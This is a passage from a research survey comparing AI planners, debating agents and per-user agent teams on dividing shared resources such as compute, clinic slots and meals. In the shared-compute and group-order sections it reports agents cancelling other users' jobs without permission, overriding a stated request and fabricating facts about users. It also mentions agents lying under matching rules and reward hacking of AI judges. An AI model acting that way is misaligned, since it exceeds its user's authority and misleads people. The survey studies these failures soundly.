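In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can already see all the information. One strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judges' score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points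 over consultancy, which has no critic. In the other two, it had no clear effect.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failed pairings, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection itself as evidence. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

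The critic in that experiment was free to agree with the proposer, so it was more like a reviewer than an advocate. Carro and colleagues instead assigned the sides. They chose unfamiliar scientific topics and recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final accuracy under debate was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each condition had only about 100 people, so chance could account for the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

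AI judges started out knowing most of the answers, and debate helped only some of them.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically reliable. Gemma, a very small model, did slightly worse than chance after reading arguments from a much stronger model. A persuasive false argument can apparently reduce a weak judge's accuracy more than a true one improves it.

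*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single consultant trying to persuade AI judges about Covid and climate claims. Consultants who were right improved the judges' accuracy more than debates did, but a confident consultant who was wrong sharply reduced it. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge.

Using several judges can help if they decide separately. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' choices after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges that discussed the case showed the same conformity as cooperative debaters. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, or 54% if the panel had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised the accuracy of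 panels of seven judges built from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring. In other work they cite, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

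None of these results shows that two advocates are better than a neutral planner. A consultant argues for one side and may have been told to defend a wrong answer, whereas a neutral investigator would report evidence for both sides. The closest substitute for a planner in these experiments is a judge who answers without hearing from anyone. Debate reliably produces more accurate answers than that judge mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks.

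### A debate over hospital patients

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studied debates about dividing scarce goods rather than answering factual questions. Two agents had to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent worked from an ethical framework, with passages from a philosopher such as Mill or Rawls. The other either had no framework or had instructions to favor patients by race, age, sex and wealth. They exchanged proposals and criticisms for three rounds, then each submitted a final allocation. The experiment ran 600 debates, one for every combination of 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent.

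Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerged from the exchange, and that the agents together could reach fairer allocations than either would have alone. Their averages support a weaker claim. One measure was the share of needs met for the worst-served patient. When the first agent followed Rawls and debated the biased opponent, its final allocations averaged 0.59 on this measure, while the opponent's averaged only 0.06. The two agents had not converged, and a hospital would still have had to choose between their allocations. The statistical tests compared the two agents with each other, so they don't show whether debating improved on what one agent would have done alone.

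The measure is also crude because it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one unit of medicine scores as well as fifteen. The agents did not reliably follow the welfare rule they were given. The agent with a utilitarian framework scored lower on expected survival (5.17) than the agent told to give priority to the disadvantaged (5.54).

In one transcript, two agents debating how to divide a hospital's 45 units of one medicine ended up exceeding the supply. Their first-round plans used 45 and 40 units. The utilitarian agent then accepted most of its opponent's plan but added 10 units for a patient with a resistant infection without reducing anyone else's share, which brought the total to 50. The opponent gave another patient three more units, bringing the total to 53, and neither agent corrected the excess. The worst-served patient's score also fell, from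 0.50 in the utilitarian agent's first plan to 0.25.

This was a single case, under tighter limits than those in the main results. But Chaki and colleagues left impossible allocations out of their statistical tests, so the tests don't measure how often debate produces them. A program that adds up the units and rejects any plan over the limit would catch the error with very little computation.

### How far the results apply to dividing goods

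An agent that changes its answer in a quiz gives up nothing, but if Viktor's agent on the computing cluster agrees to five experiments instead of ten, Viktor loses five experiments. When agents are dividing resources, conformity therefore spreads mistakes and also moves resources toward whichever party holds out longest.

Voting works on factual questions because right answers agree while wrong answers tend to differ, but advocates vote for their own parties' interests. Of the three clinics sharing ten units, A can use four and C can use six, so A and C could vote to take everything and leave B with nothing. Voting is still useful for a planner with a stated welfare rule, which could produce several plans independently and combine them. If the goods are divisible, the average of several plans that stay within the budget also stays within it, whereas the hospital agents' compromise exceeded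 the budget.

In a judged debate about facts, one side is also certain to be right. But two clinics that each demand a whole grant may both be wrong, and a judge who has to choose between their proposals can't choose an equal split, even if the evidence supports one. A better argument doesn't settle whether to maximize the total benefit or the smallest benefit any party receives, either.

Like the evidence from courts, these results apply most directly to factual questions, such as how many tokens Nadia's runs will need. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest a way to check her agent's estimate that takes little compute and can be used under either design. One independent critic reviews the estimate once, and the decision maker checks the critic's objections against the usage records.

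## Experiments comparing one AI agent per user with one agent for all

To test whether advocates or a planner divide resources better, researchers have to give AI agents users who want different things and measure what the users get. The fullest comparison so far is by Paliskara and colleagues, who ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models. Their study includes the computing cluster shared by Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa.

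In each scenario they compared three arrangements. A coordinator, their name for a planner, served every user. In a team, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. A silent team was the same but without messages.

### What counted as a good outcome

On the cluster, only finished jobs earn points. Nadia's 40 runs are all worth the same. Viktor's first finished experiment is worth 2.6 points, the second 2.0, and so on down to 0.15 for the tenth, so the first five are worth about 82% as much as all ten. Paliskara and colleagues then weight each researcher's points by the priority of the work and compare the group's total with the best possible total. The agents never see the points and have to infer priorities from what the users say about deadlines and consequences. The 25 scenarios of this kind have 4, 8 or 16 users.

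The second setting is a merge queue. Four programmers each want a bug fix added to shared software before a release deadline, but every fix must first pass automatic tests on one or two shared machines. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the tests need 130 minutes and the single machine has only 105 available. The score is again the value delivered as a share of what the best feasible plan would deliver.

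In the third setting, patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment. It succeeds only if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. Each of the 12 medical problems has two versions. In one problem, Dennis Ashfold takes the blood thinner warfarin and needs a test on the day he starts any drug that interacts with it. In the first version, he explains this himself. In the second, he asks only to move next week's routine test, and an hour later his daughter, calling about her inhaler, mentions that he began an antibiotic last night. A coordinator hears both calls, but in a team the two calls go to different agents.

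The last setting covers group meals and trips. In one example, four colleagues, one of whom, Darius, has celiac disease, share a $92 dinner budget. In his notes, Darius asks the team not to spend the budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes are enough. The score is how often the final order follows this one request, so it doesn't measure how well the division suits everyone else.

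### The coordinator's lead

The coordinator's average result across the scenarios was better in every setting. The table leaves out the clinic, where the results depend on how the facts arrive.

| Setting | Opus 5, team and coordinator | Sonnet 5, team and coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | 30% and 64% | 12% and 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% and 92% | 78% and 93% |
| Group orders and trips | 44% and 88% | 37% and 75% |

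Without messages, the teams did very poorly in two settings. On shared compute, they reached 7% of the best outcome with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In a group order, they rarely honored the request.

The coordinator did better on average, but not in every scenario. On shared compute, it won all 22 scenarios with usable results for Opus 5, 20 of 25 for Sonnet 5, and 18 of 25 for Qwen3.8-max. As coordinator, Opus 5 still left more than a third of the possible value unclaimed.

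In the clinic, the gap was usually small when each patient gave all the facts in one call.

| Model | All facts in one call, team and coordinator | Facts spread over several calls, team and coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71% and 83% | 70% and 85% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85% and 89% | 45% and 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% and 97% | 57% and 93% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% and 90% | 45% and 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% and 92% | 68% and 76% |

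The team's average shortfall grew from about 6 points to about 20 when the facts were spread out, so for most of these models, much of the difficulty with separate agents was getting one patient's facts to the agent that could act on them. Opus 5's team, however, did equally badly in both versions.

### Why the teams did worse

Many agents on the cluster never tried to change anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that tried was 66% in teams of four (two or three agents) and 10% in teams of sixteen (one or two agents). With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% (about three agents) to 25% (four agents). Larger teams had more jobs to manage but hardly any more agents managing them, and every job kept spending the shared budget by default. Low participation, late starts and spending on unfinished jobs were all correlated with lower scores, but the groups also had different jobs to do.

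The teams also failed to put the most valuable work first. In the merge queue, they merged the more valuable of two fixes first between 19% and 49% of the time. A random order would do so half the time, and the coordinator did so at least 97% of the time.

Some agents did set priorities, but by cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without permission. On the cluster, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5's did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5's never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that cancels a low-value job does what a planner would do, but its user gave it no authority over anyone else's work. The total score rewards the cancellation, though the person who lost the job would probably object.

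That excuse did not apply to overrides in group orders. Paliskara and colleagues counted an edit as an override if it violated the special request, for instance by removing one of Darius's side dishes. At least one override occurred in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In one run, Sonnet 5's agents made 519.

In 58% of Opus 5's group orders and 53% of Sonnet 5's, an agent also stated as fact something about its user that none of its information supported. The theories in which rival advocates reveal the truth assume that nobody can fabricate evidence, but these agents did so even though their users had little to gain. However, an AI judge identified the fabrications, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. The experiment also doesn't show that overrides or fabrications caused the lower scores.

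There is better evidence that messages arrived too late. A message reached an agent only at the start of its next turn, so an agent in the middle of a long turn could place the order before seeing it. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Groups honored the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the agent had it in view and in 19% to 36% when it didn't. Late messages can't be the whole explanation, because even when the agent had the request in view, groups honored it less often than either Claude coordinator did.

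In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often failed to act on facts they had. When facts were spread out, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end of the run for 80% of the patients they failed. The agents tended to offer a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. They also did better without messages, succeeding 81% of the time compared with 69.5% with messages on the same runs. The silent agents could still read one another's notes on patients' records, and notes may be a better way than conversation to share facts that each belong to a particular patient.

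### Teams that beat the coordinator

The remedies differed because the causes did. On the cluster, the most effective remedy was a team lead told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource. Teams with such a lead beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, whether the lead had sole control of the jobs or could only advise, but they didn't do so reliably in groups of sixteen. The figures for Sonnet 5 are less certain because technical errors removed 227 of its 500 runs with this kind of lead in sole control.

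Having a lead does not always improve results. The hardest merge-queue scenario separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of knowing the priorities.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a lead, all given a priority order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |
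| Team without a lead, given the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with the last fix dropped at once | 83% | 95% |

Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse. They did best with a priority order and, in most cases, an immediate decision about which fix to leave out. The last four rows are based on four or five runs each, so the differences among them may be due to chance. The release manager set the priority order, so a person had already made the hardest part of the decision and those teams mainly had to carry it out.

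In the clinic, better instructions were enough to put the teams of agents ahead of the coordinators. The best set directed every agent to check which routine appointments could move before turning away an urgent caller, to act on facts that came from a relative, and to book before ending the call. Across both versions of the scenarios, Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Sonnet 5's team rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for its coordinator.

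Instructions helped less with group orders. Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents house rules, such as asking before changing someone else's items. With these rules, Opus 5's teams honored the request 58% of the time, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5's teams did so 61% of the time, up from 37%. Both rates were still well below those of the models' coordinators. When agents overrode another user's items, they still did so before receiving any message from that user's agent more than 90% of the time.

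A software check that blocked an agent from placing an order while it had unread messages worked better than a rule. The researchers tested the check by rerunning orders that had failed. With no change, 45.5% of Opus 5's failures and 30.3% of Sonnet 5's succeeded the second time, which shows how much luck is involved. With the check, the success rates were 73.1% and 62.3%. Letting only one designated agent place the order made almost no difference, presumably because that agent could still order before reading its messages.

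### How fair the comparison was

The coordinator started with a large advantage because it received every request in full. On the cluster, its opening message described all four researchers' jobs, including the tokens each would need and why they mattered. Nadia's agent began with only Nadia's request and had to learn the rest from the other agents. The comparison therefore changes both the number of agents and how much each one knows at the start. An organization that wants the coordinator's results needs somebody to collect the requests and write that message, and the experiment doesn't count this work.

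The remedies gave the separate agents an advantage. The coordinator received none of the clinic instructions and had no rule for ranking jobs on the cluster. With the same guidance, it might also have improved. The teams that beat it show that separate agents can do very well with good instructions, but not that they do better than an equally well-instructed planner.

Paliskara and colleagues also screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%. They wanted to ensure that the medicine and the booking system were not too hard in themselves, but the screening selected scenarios that suit coordinators.

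The coordinator's lead probably isn't due to more computation. In one run of 74 of the scenarios, the Opus 5 team with messages got less done than the coordinator, even though it accounted for about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used across all the arrangements.

A more important limitation is that the users were honest and often generous, which makes a planner that relies on what they say look very good. If Rosa had called her build urgent instead of admitting that it could wait, the coordinator would have had no obvious way to detect the false claim, and the experiment doesn't test what it would have done.

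### When the agents all want the same thing

The teams in those scenarios had both divided loyalties and divided information. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much trouble divided information causes alone. It gives agents different facts but a single shared reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense.

The benchmark has 180 problems. In two-thirds of them, two agents design a menu, and each knows only some of the ingredients in stock and the guests' tastes. In the rest, three agents divide ten tasks among themselves. Each knows its own resources and part of the common supply, and one of them has the final say. A plan's score is its value as a percentage of the best possible, or zero if it uses more than is available. The baseline is a single agent that has all the facts and answers once.

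On the menus, the single agent did better with all seven models, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-4.1-mini scored 95% alone on the simpler menus and 12% when two copies of it had to talk to each other, a gap that conflicting interests can't explain. Results on the task-allocation problems were mixed. The table shows them for agents that could use a calculator and a program that computes the best plan.

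| Model | Agents that each know part | One agent that knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 53% | 70% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 28% |

Three of the smaller models did much better when they deliberated. GPT-4.1-mini also did better without the tools, at 50% against 41%. After reading the transcripts, Wang and colleagues concluded that discussion gave the agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes.

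The single planner seems to have scored lower mainly because more of its plans were infeasible. With tools, GPT-4.1-mini produced a feasible plan 48% of the time as a single planner and 80% of the time when deliberating. Among feasible plans, the single planner's averaged about 93% of the best possible value and the deliberating agents' about 85%. The other two models show the same pattern. However, the single planner answered only once, while the deliberating agents had up to six rounds. A program that rejects infeasible plans and asks for another might give the single planner the same benefit with much less computation.

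Wang and colleagues then let agents deliberate when each had all the facts. This beat both other arrangements for the four models they tested. GPT-5.1 reached 99% with tools and GPT-4.1-mini 96%. So pooling the facts and reconsidering the plan both help, and an allocation system can do both without giving any party an advocate.

GPT-5.1 agents did worse when information was split between them, even though they had evidently exchanged most of what mattered. By the last round of discussion, the solver was proposing plans worth 97% on average, but the agents never adopted its plan exactly, and their own plans averaged 76%. Opus 5 in the clinic also failed to use information it had. All of these models are older than the ones in the clinic and ran with their internal reasoning switched off, so newer ones may do better.

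### Free negotiation against a central formula

A planner can be an AI agent or a published formula, like those that assign school places. With a formula, an AI agent can report each party's wishes. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared this arrangement with negotiation among the same kinds of agents.

Five agents had to pair up with five others, such as job seekers with companies or students with schools. In one version of free negotiation, the researchers put agents together at random each round, and in the other, the job seekers chose whom to approach. Either way, they had up to 30 rounds to talk, apply and accept. Under the formulas, each job seeker only submitted a ranking. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of seven procedures, three stories, five sets of preferences and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

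They judged the results on stability and efficiency. A set of pairs is stable if no job seeker and company both prefer each other to the partners they got. It is efficient if no job seeker could do better without another job seeker doing worse.

Deferred acceptance, the method Boston adopted for its schools, produced a stable result at least 86% of the time under every combination of conditions. Negotiation between random partners never did so more than 60% of the time. Letting job seekers choose whom to approach raised the rate, but it was still below 70% in most conditions. The formula that most often produced an efficient result let job seekers choose in a random order. It did so at least 99% of the time, while random-partner negotiation never exceeded 46%.

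Negotiation occasionally worked very well. When job seekers chose whom to approach, they reached a stable result in 99% or 100% of trials under three combinations of conditions. With GPT-5.2 and one set of preferences, the results were efficient 88% of the time on average. But to count on such results, a designer would have to know in advance that the parties' preferences fit together this well.

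Every agent knew everyone's preferences, so hidden information can't have caused these failures. Under Nash's theory, bargainers who know each other's preferences should waste nothing. The failures fit the poor coordination seen in the other experiments better than they fit Myerson and Satterthwaite's explanation.

A formula needs honest rankings, and the AI agents gave them more often than people did. The figures for people come from earlier laboratory studies. The comparison is most direct for the last two methods, where the agents received the same instructions as the human subjects.

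| Method | Strategy-proof? | Honest rankings, AI agents | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Deferred acceptance, adjusted for efficiency | No | 87% | About 70% |

The adjusted method sets aside some priorities that hurt other applicants without helping the applicant who holds them. It isn't strategy-proof, yet people are more honest under it than under the original. The AI agents were more honest under the original, as theory predicts. They were least honest under the old Boston mechanism, which rewards lying, and lying often got them a better partner and left someone else worse off. An operator who gives every family or team an AI agent can therefore expect fewer pointless lies but more that benefit the liar, which strengthens the case for a strategy-proof rule.

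Top trading cycles, the method that lets applicants swap priorities, was the one exception. It is strategy-proof, but Gemini's honesty under it was mostly between 70% and 90%. In some job-market trials, fewer than half of the results were efficient. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too cleverly about them. The researchers also noticed agents recalling a method's name and the advice to be honest, although the instructions mentioned neither. Agents may therefore be less honest under an unfamiliar formula that an office wrote itself, even if it is strategy-proof.

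### What a separate agent can keep private

A planner works best when everyone tells it everything, but people may have good reasons not to. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reluctance worsens scheduling. Five AI agents each manage one person's calendar and see only that calendar. They have to arrange five meetings, one after another, with three people in each. To make room, they often have to move existing appointments, some of which are more trouble to move than others.

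The disadvantage of privacy is clearest in the results for the benchmark's simple programs, which follow a fixed procedure. The figures are for calendars on which some entries are harder to move than others. Excess cost is the disruption beyond that of the best schedule.

| Procedure | What it reveals | Meetings arranged | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer sees the cost of every slot | All costs | 100% | 0.32 |
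| Participants only propose times and reply | Very little | 63% | 3.64 |
| Procedure set for maximum privacy | Nothing measurable | 49% | 2.08 |

The first procedure in effect gives each meeting its own small planner. It arranged every meeting with little disruption, while the most private procedure arranged only about half of them.

The AI agents fell between these extremes. Depending on the model, they arranged 77% to 84% of the meetings on these calendars and 77% to 93% when everything was equally easy to move. Some calendar entries gave sensitive reasons, such as an appointment at an eating disorder clinic, but Zou and colleagues found no case in which an agent revealed one.

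Keeping quiet about costs was more harmful. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its users' calendars, but it had the highest excess cost and divided the burden least evenly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints 6% of the time, compared with 29% for the other models, so the other agents could not tell whose appointment was hardest to move. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they prohibited agents from sharing their costs and allowed only general remarks about difficulty.

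Privacy and a fair division don't always conflict. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least on these calendars and also had the lowest excess cost and the most even burden. But it arranged only 77% of the meetings, and the cost measure leaves out meetings that never happened. Privacy and fairness both seem to depend on which facts an agent shares. Saying "Tuesday morning would be very hard to move" helps the group and reveals much less than giving the reason.

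CalBench has no language-model coordinator, and it assumes that agents report truthfully. A person who gains by claiming that no appointment can be moved would be hard to catch when nobody else can see their calendar.

In principle, one shared agent could read every user's calendar and tell the participants only the time of the meeting, but it would have to keep each user's secrets while working for all the others. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests shared agents on keeping secrets, arranging meetings, and handling conflicting orders from people of different rank, such as a chief executive who halts a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. Even if a shared agent reveals no secrets to other users, it still has access to them, so every user has to trust whoever runs it. A shared agent therefore suits colleagues with one employer better than rivals.

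## Experiments on deadlock and overuse among AI agents

Rivals who don't trust a shared agent have to let their own agents deal with one another. Even capable agents can then fail as a group, either by never settling on a division or by taking so much that the resource runs out.

### AI bargainers nearly always reach a deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had an AI buyer and an AI seller bargain over how many units the buyer would order under a supply contract and how much it would pay. Each unit cost 30 to make and sold in shops for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

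In the main test, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves a total of 2,160 times. The benchmark is what fully rational bargainers would do if they drew the right conclusions from each other's offers.

| | AI agents | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
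| Share of the possible gain, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Only 24 negotiations ended without a deal, but some deal was always worthwhile because the goods sold for twice what they cost to make. The two clinics with the scanner couldn't be sure that any deal was worthwhile, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on this uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can agree on how to split a gain they know exists, which is easier than reaching a deal when they don't know whether there is a gain.

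In the game in the last row of the table, each extra round shrinks a party's gain by 10% to 60%, depending on the version. A round between AI agents takes seconds, so the loss would be that large only if something else slowed the talks, such as a manager who has to approve every offer.

The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75), but they captured more of the possible gain before counting delay (98.9% compared with 91.0%). In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest never did. A simple program that calculates each side's profit before signing would catch these contracts.

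### Agents that block one another

Deadlock is more common when agents grab resources instead of negotiating. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbor to put one down.

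| Agents | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Agents that moved at random deadlocked least often, because they rarely all did the same thing. But they served fewer meals per step (0.30) than GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok (0.44 to 0.46), so a low deadlock rate doesn't by itself mean good use of the forks.

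Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models. Claude's groups still failed, but in a different way. They waited on 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini's groups, and many games ran out of time. On the computing cluster, too, many agents never acted.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several remedies on Gemini, the model that deadlocked most often. Letting the agents exchange messages once before each move barely helped, and deadlock was still at 87%. Three exchanges eliminated it in all 20 games. After one exchange, the agents know that their plans clash but have had no chance to settle who gives way. Many systems for running groups of agents allow only one exchange.

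A single added instruction, telling even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, also eliminated deadlock in 20 games. It produced more meals per step than three rounds of talk (0.73 compared with 0.56) without any extra calls to the model. A planner would give both forks to the same agent, so no agent could be left holding only one. The instruction gets much the same result without a planner, provided that somebody writes it in advance and every agent follows it.

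### People preferred the agents that helped them least

The people behind the agents may not want to let them decide. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colors differently and kept those values private. Every group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each:

- An adviser proposed a move, which the player could change or ignore.
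- A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also act without help on any turn. All three kinds of help used the same model. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain.

| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in group gain compared with no AI |
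|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and it was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help.

They attribute the pattern to a "human filter." People tend to propose small, even swaps, while the AI proposed larger trades that created more value. Players who asked an adviser for offers changed 29% of them, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Players with a coach usually kept their original offer. The delegate's offers went to the other players unchanged.

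The filter seems to explain only a small part of the difference in total gain between the adviser and delegate games. Completed trades proposed with the AI's help were about as numerous and as valuable in both. Nearly 90% of the difference came from trades that people had proposed by themselves, which were more frequent and more valuable when a delegate was available. People may have copied the delegates' better offers, or the best bargainers may have chosen to play by hand. The time limit also put the adviser at a disadvantage, because the AI took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond.

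Fewer than one person in five wanted an advocate that acts on its own. Many of the others wrote that they valued staying in control, which they would also lose under a planner.

### Draining a shared reserve

Agents that don't need one another's consent can't deadlock, but they can use up what they share. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents a shared store of electricity. Each agent produced a surplus by day and needed more than that surplus at night, so together they were short by 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round. The store could hold 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled fastest at that level, more slowly as it emptied, and not at all once empty.

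The agents were told to keep their own power on until the game ended. They knew that drawing heavily on the reserve could leave less for everyone later. They couldn't talk to one another or see what the others had taken.

When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kWh per round, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at or near its most productive level. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups ran it down to almost nothing within 24 rounds. During the first 12 rounds, the GPT agents requested an average of only 4% more than the maximum refill, but this was enough to drain the reserve. Once the reserve fell below half, it refilled more slowly, and the gap between requests and refill widened.

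Not counting wear on the reserve, the agents could have prevented this by saving a combined 1.8 kWh or so per round, less than 5% of what they used at night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what a planner would do if it chose one policy for all four users to maximize the group's service over time, and what the four users would do if each cared only about their own service. The planner preserved the reserve. The self-interested users also preserved it if they valued each round at least 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, they drained it much as the AI agents had, while the planner still preserved it.

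The AI agents had a common-pool problem, like departments that share a budget, but a little more patience would have overcome it. The planner needed less patience because it counted the harm that each withdrawal did to all four users. However, the planner was a calculation using the exact equations for the reserve, not an AI agent. An AI planner that reasoned as the four agents did might make similar mistakes. More reasoning effort helped the Gemini agents a great deal but did nothing for the other two models.

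*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes GovSim, an earlier test that also gave groups of language models a renewable resource. Most of them failed to preserve it. The newer models in the energy study succeeded only when they didn't have to give anything up. The games differ too much to show whether models have improved.

### Mediators and contracts

Self-interested agents can still cooperate if the rules make it worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules in four games where each player does best by exploiting the others. In the simplest game, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each agent therefore scores higher by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

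A mediator can change this by promising to cooperate for both agents if both delegate their decision to it, and to refuse for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent has delegated, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and only 1 by deciding for itself. A contract can also work if it requires an agent that refuses to give 2 points to a partner that cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2 points and refusing earns 1, whatever the partner does.

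Six models played in every combination. They designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The percentages show where the results fell between nobody cooperating (0%) and everyone cooperating (100%). For the last column, the researchers simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best.

| Rule | All models equally common | After users switch models |
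|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation among changing partners | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any rule, competition made cooperation even rarer. With a mediator or contract, competition pushed out models that cooperated badly, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate its decision to the mediator.

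Repetition worked fairly well in these games, but the energy agents drained their reserve even though they played 24 rounds together. An important difference is that they couldn't see who had taken too much, so they couldn't respond. A shared log of withdrawals might have helped, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test one.

The mediator is in effect a small planner that the parties write themselves and may decline to use, so it is attractive to rivals who wouldn't accept a planner run by somebody else. Contracts require a way to transfer benefits between parties and someone to enforce payment, so they suit companies buying computing time better than patients waiting for organs. Tewolde and colleagues' games had only two or three players with a few simple choices, and agreeing on a contract for a cluster with 92 jobs would be much harder.

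### When every advocate runs on the same model

People usually respond differently to the same situation, but advocates running on the same model may respond alike, even if they never communicate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4-mini choose each day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so every trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly.

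Each day the agents read a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. With this tip alone, their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents then took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, yet this pattern lasted for 100 rounds in all ten groups. Hardly any agents switched, apparently because they all reasoned alike and each expected the others to move.

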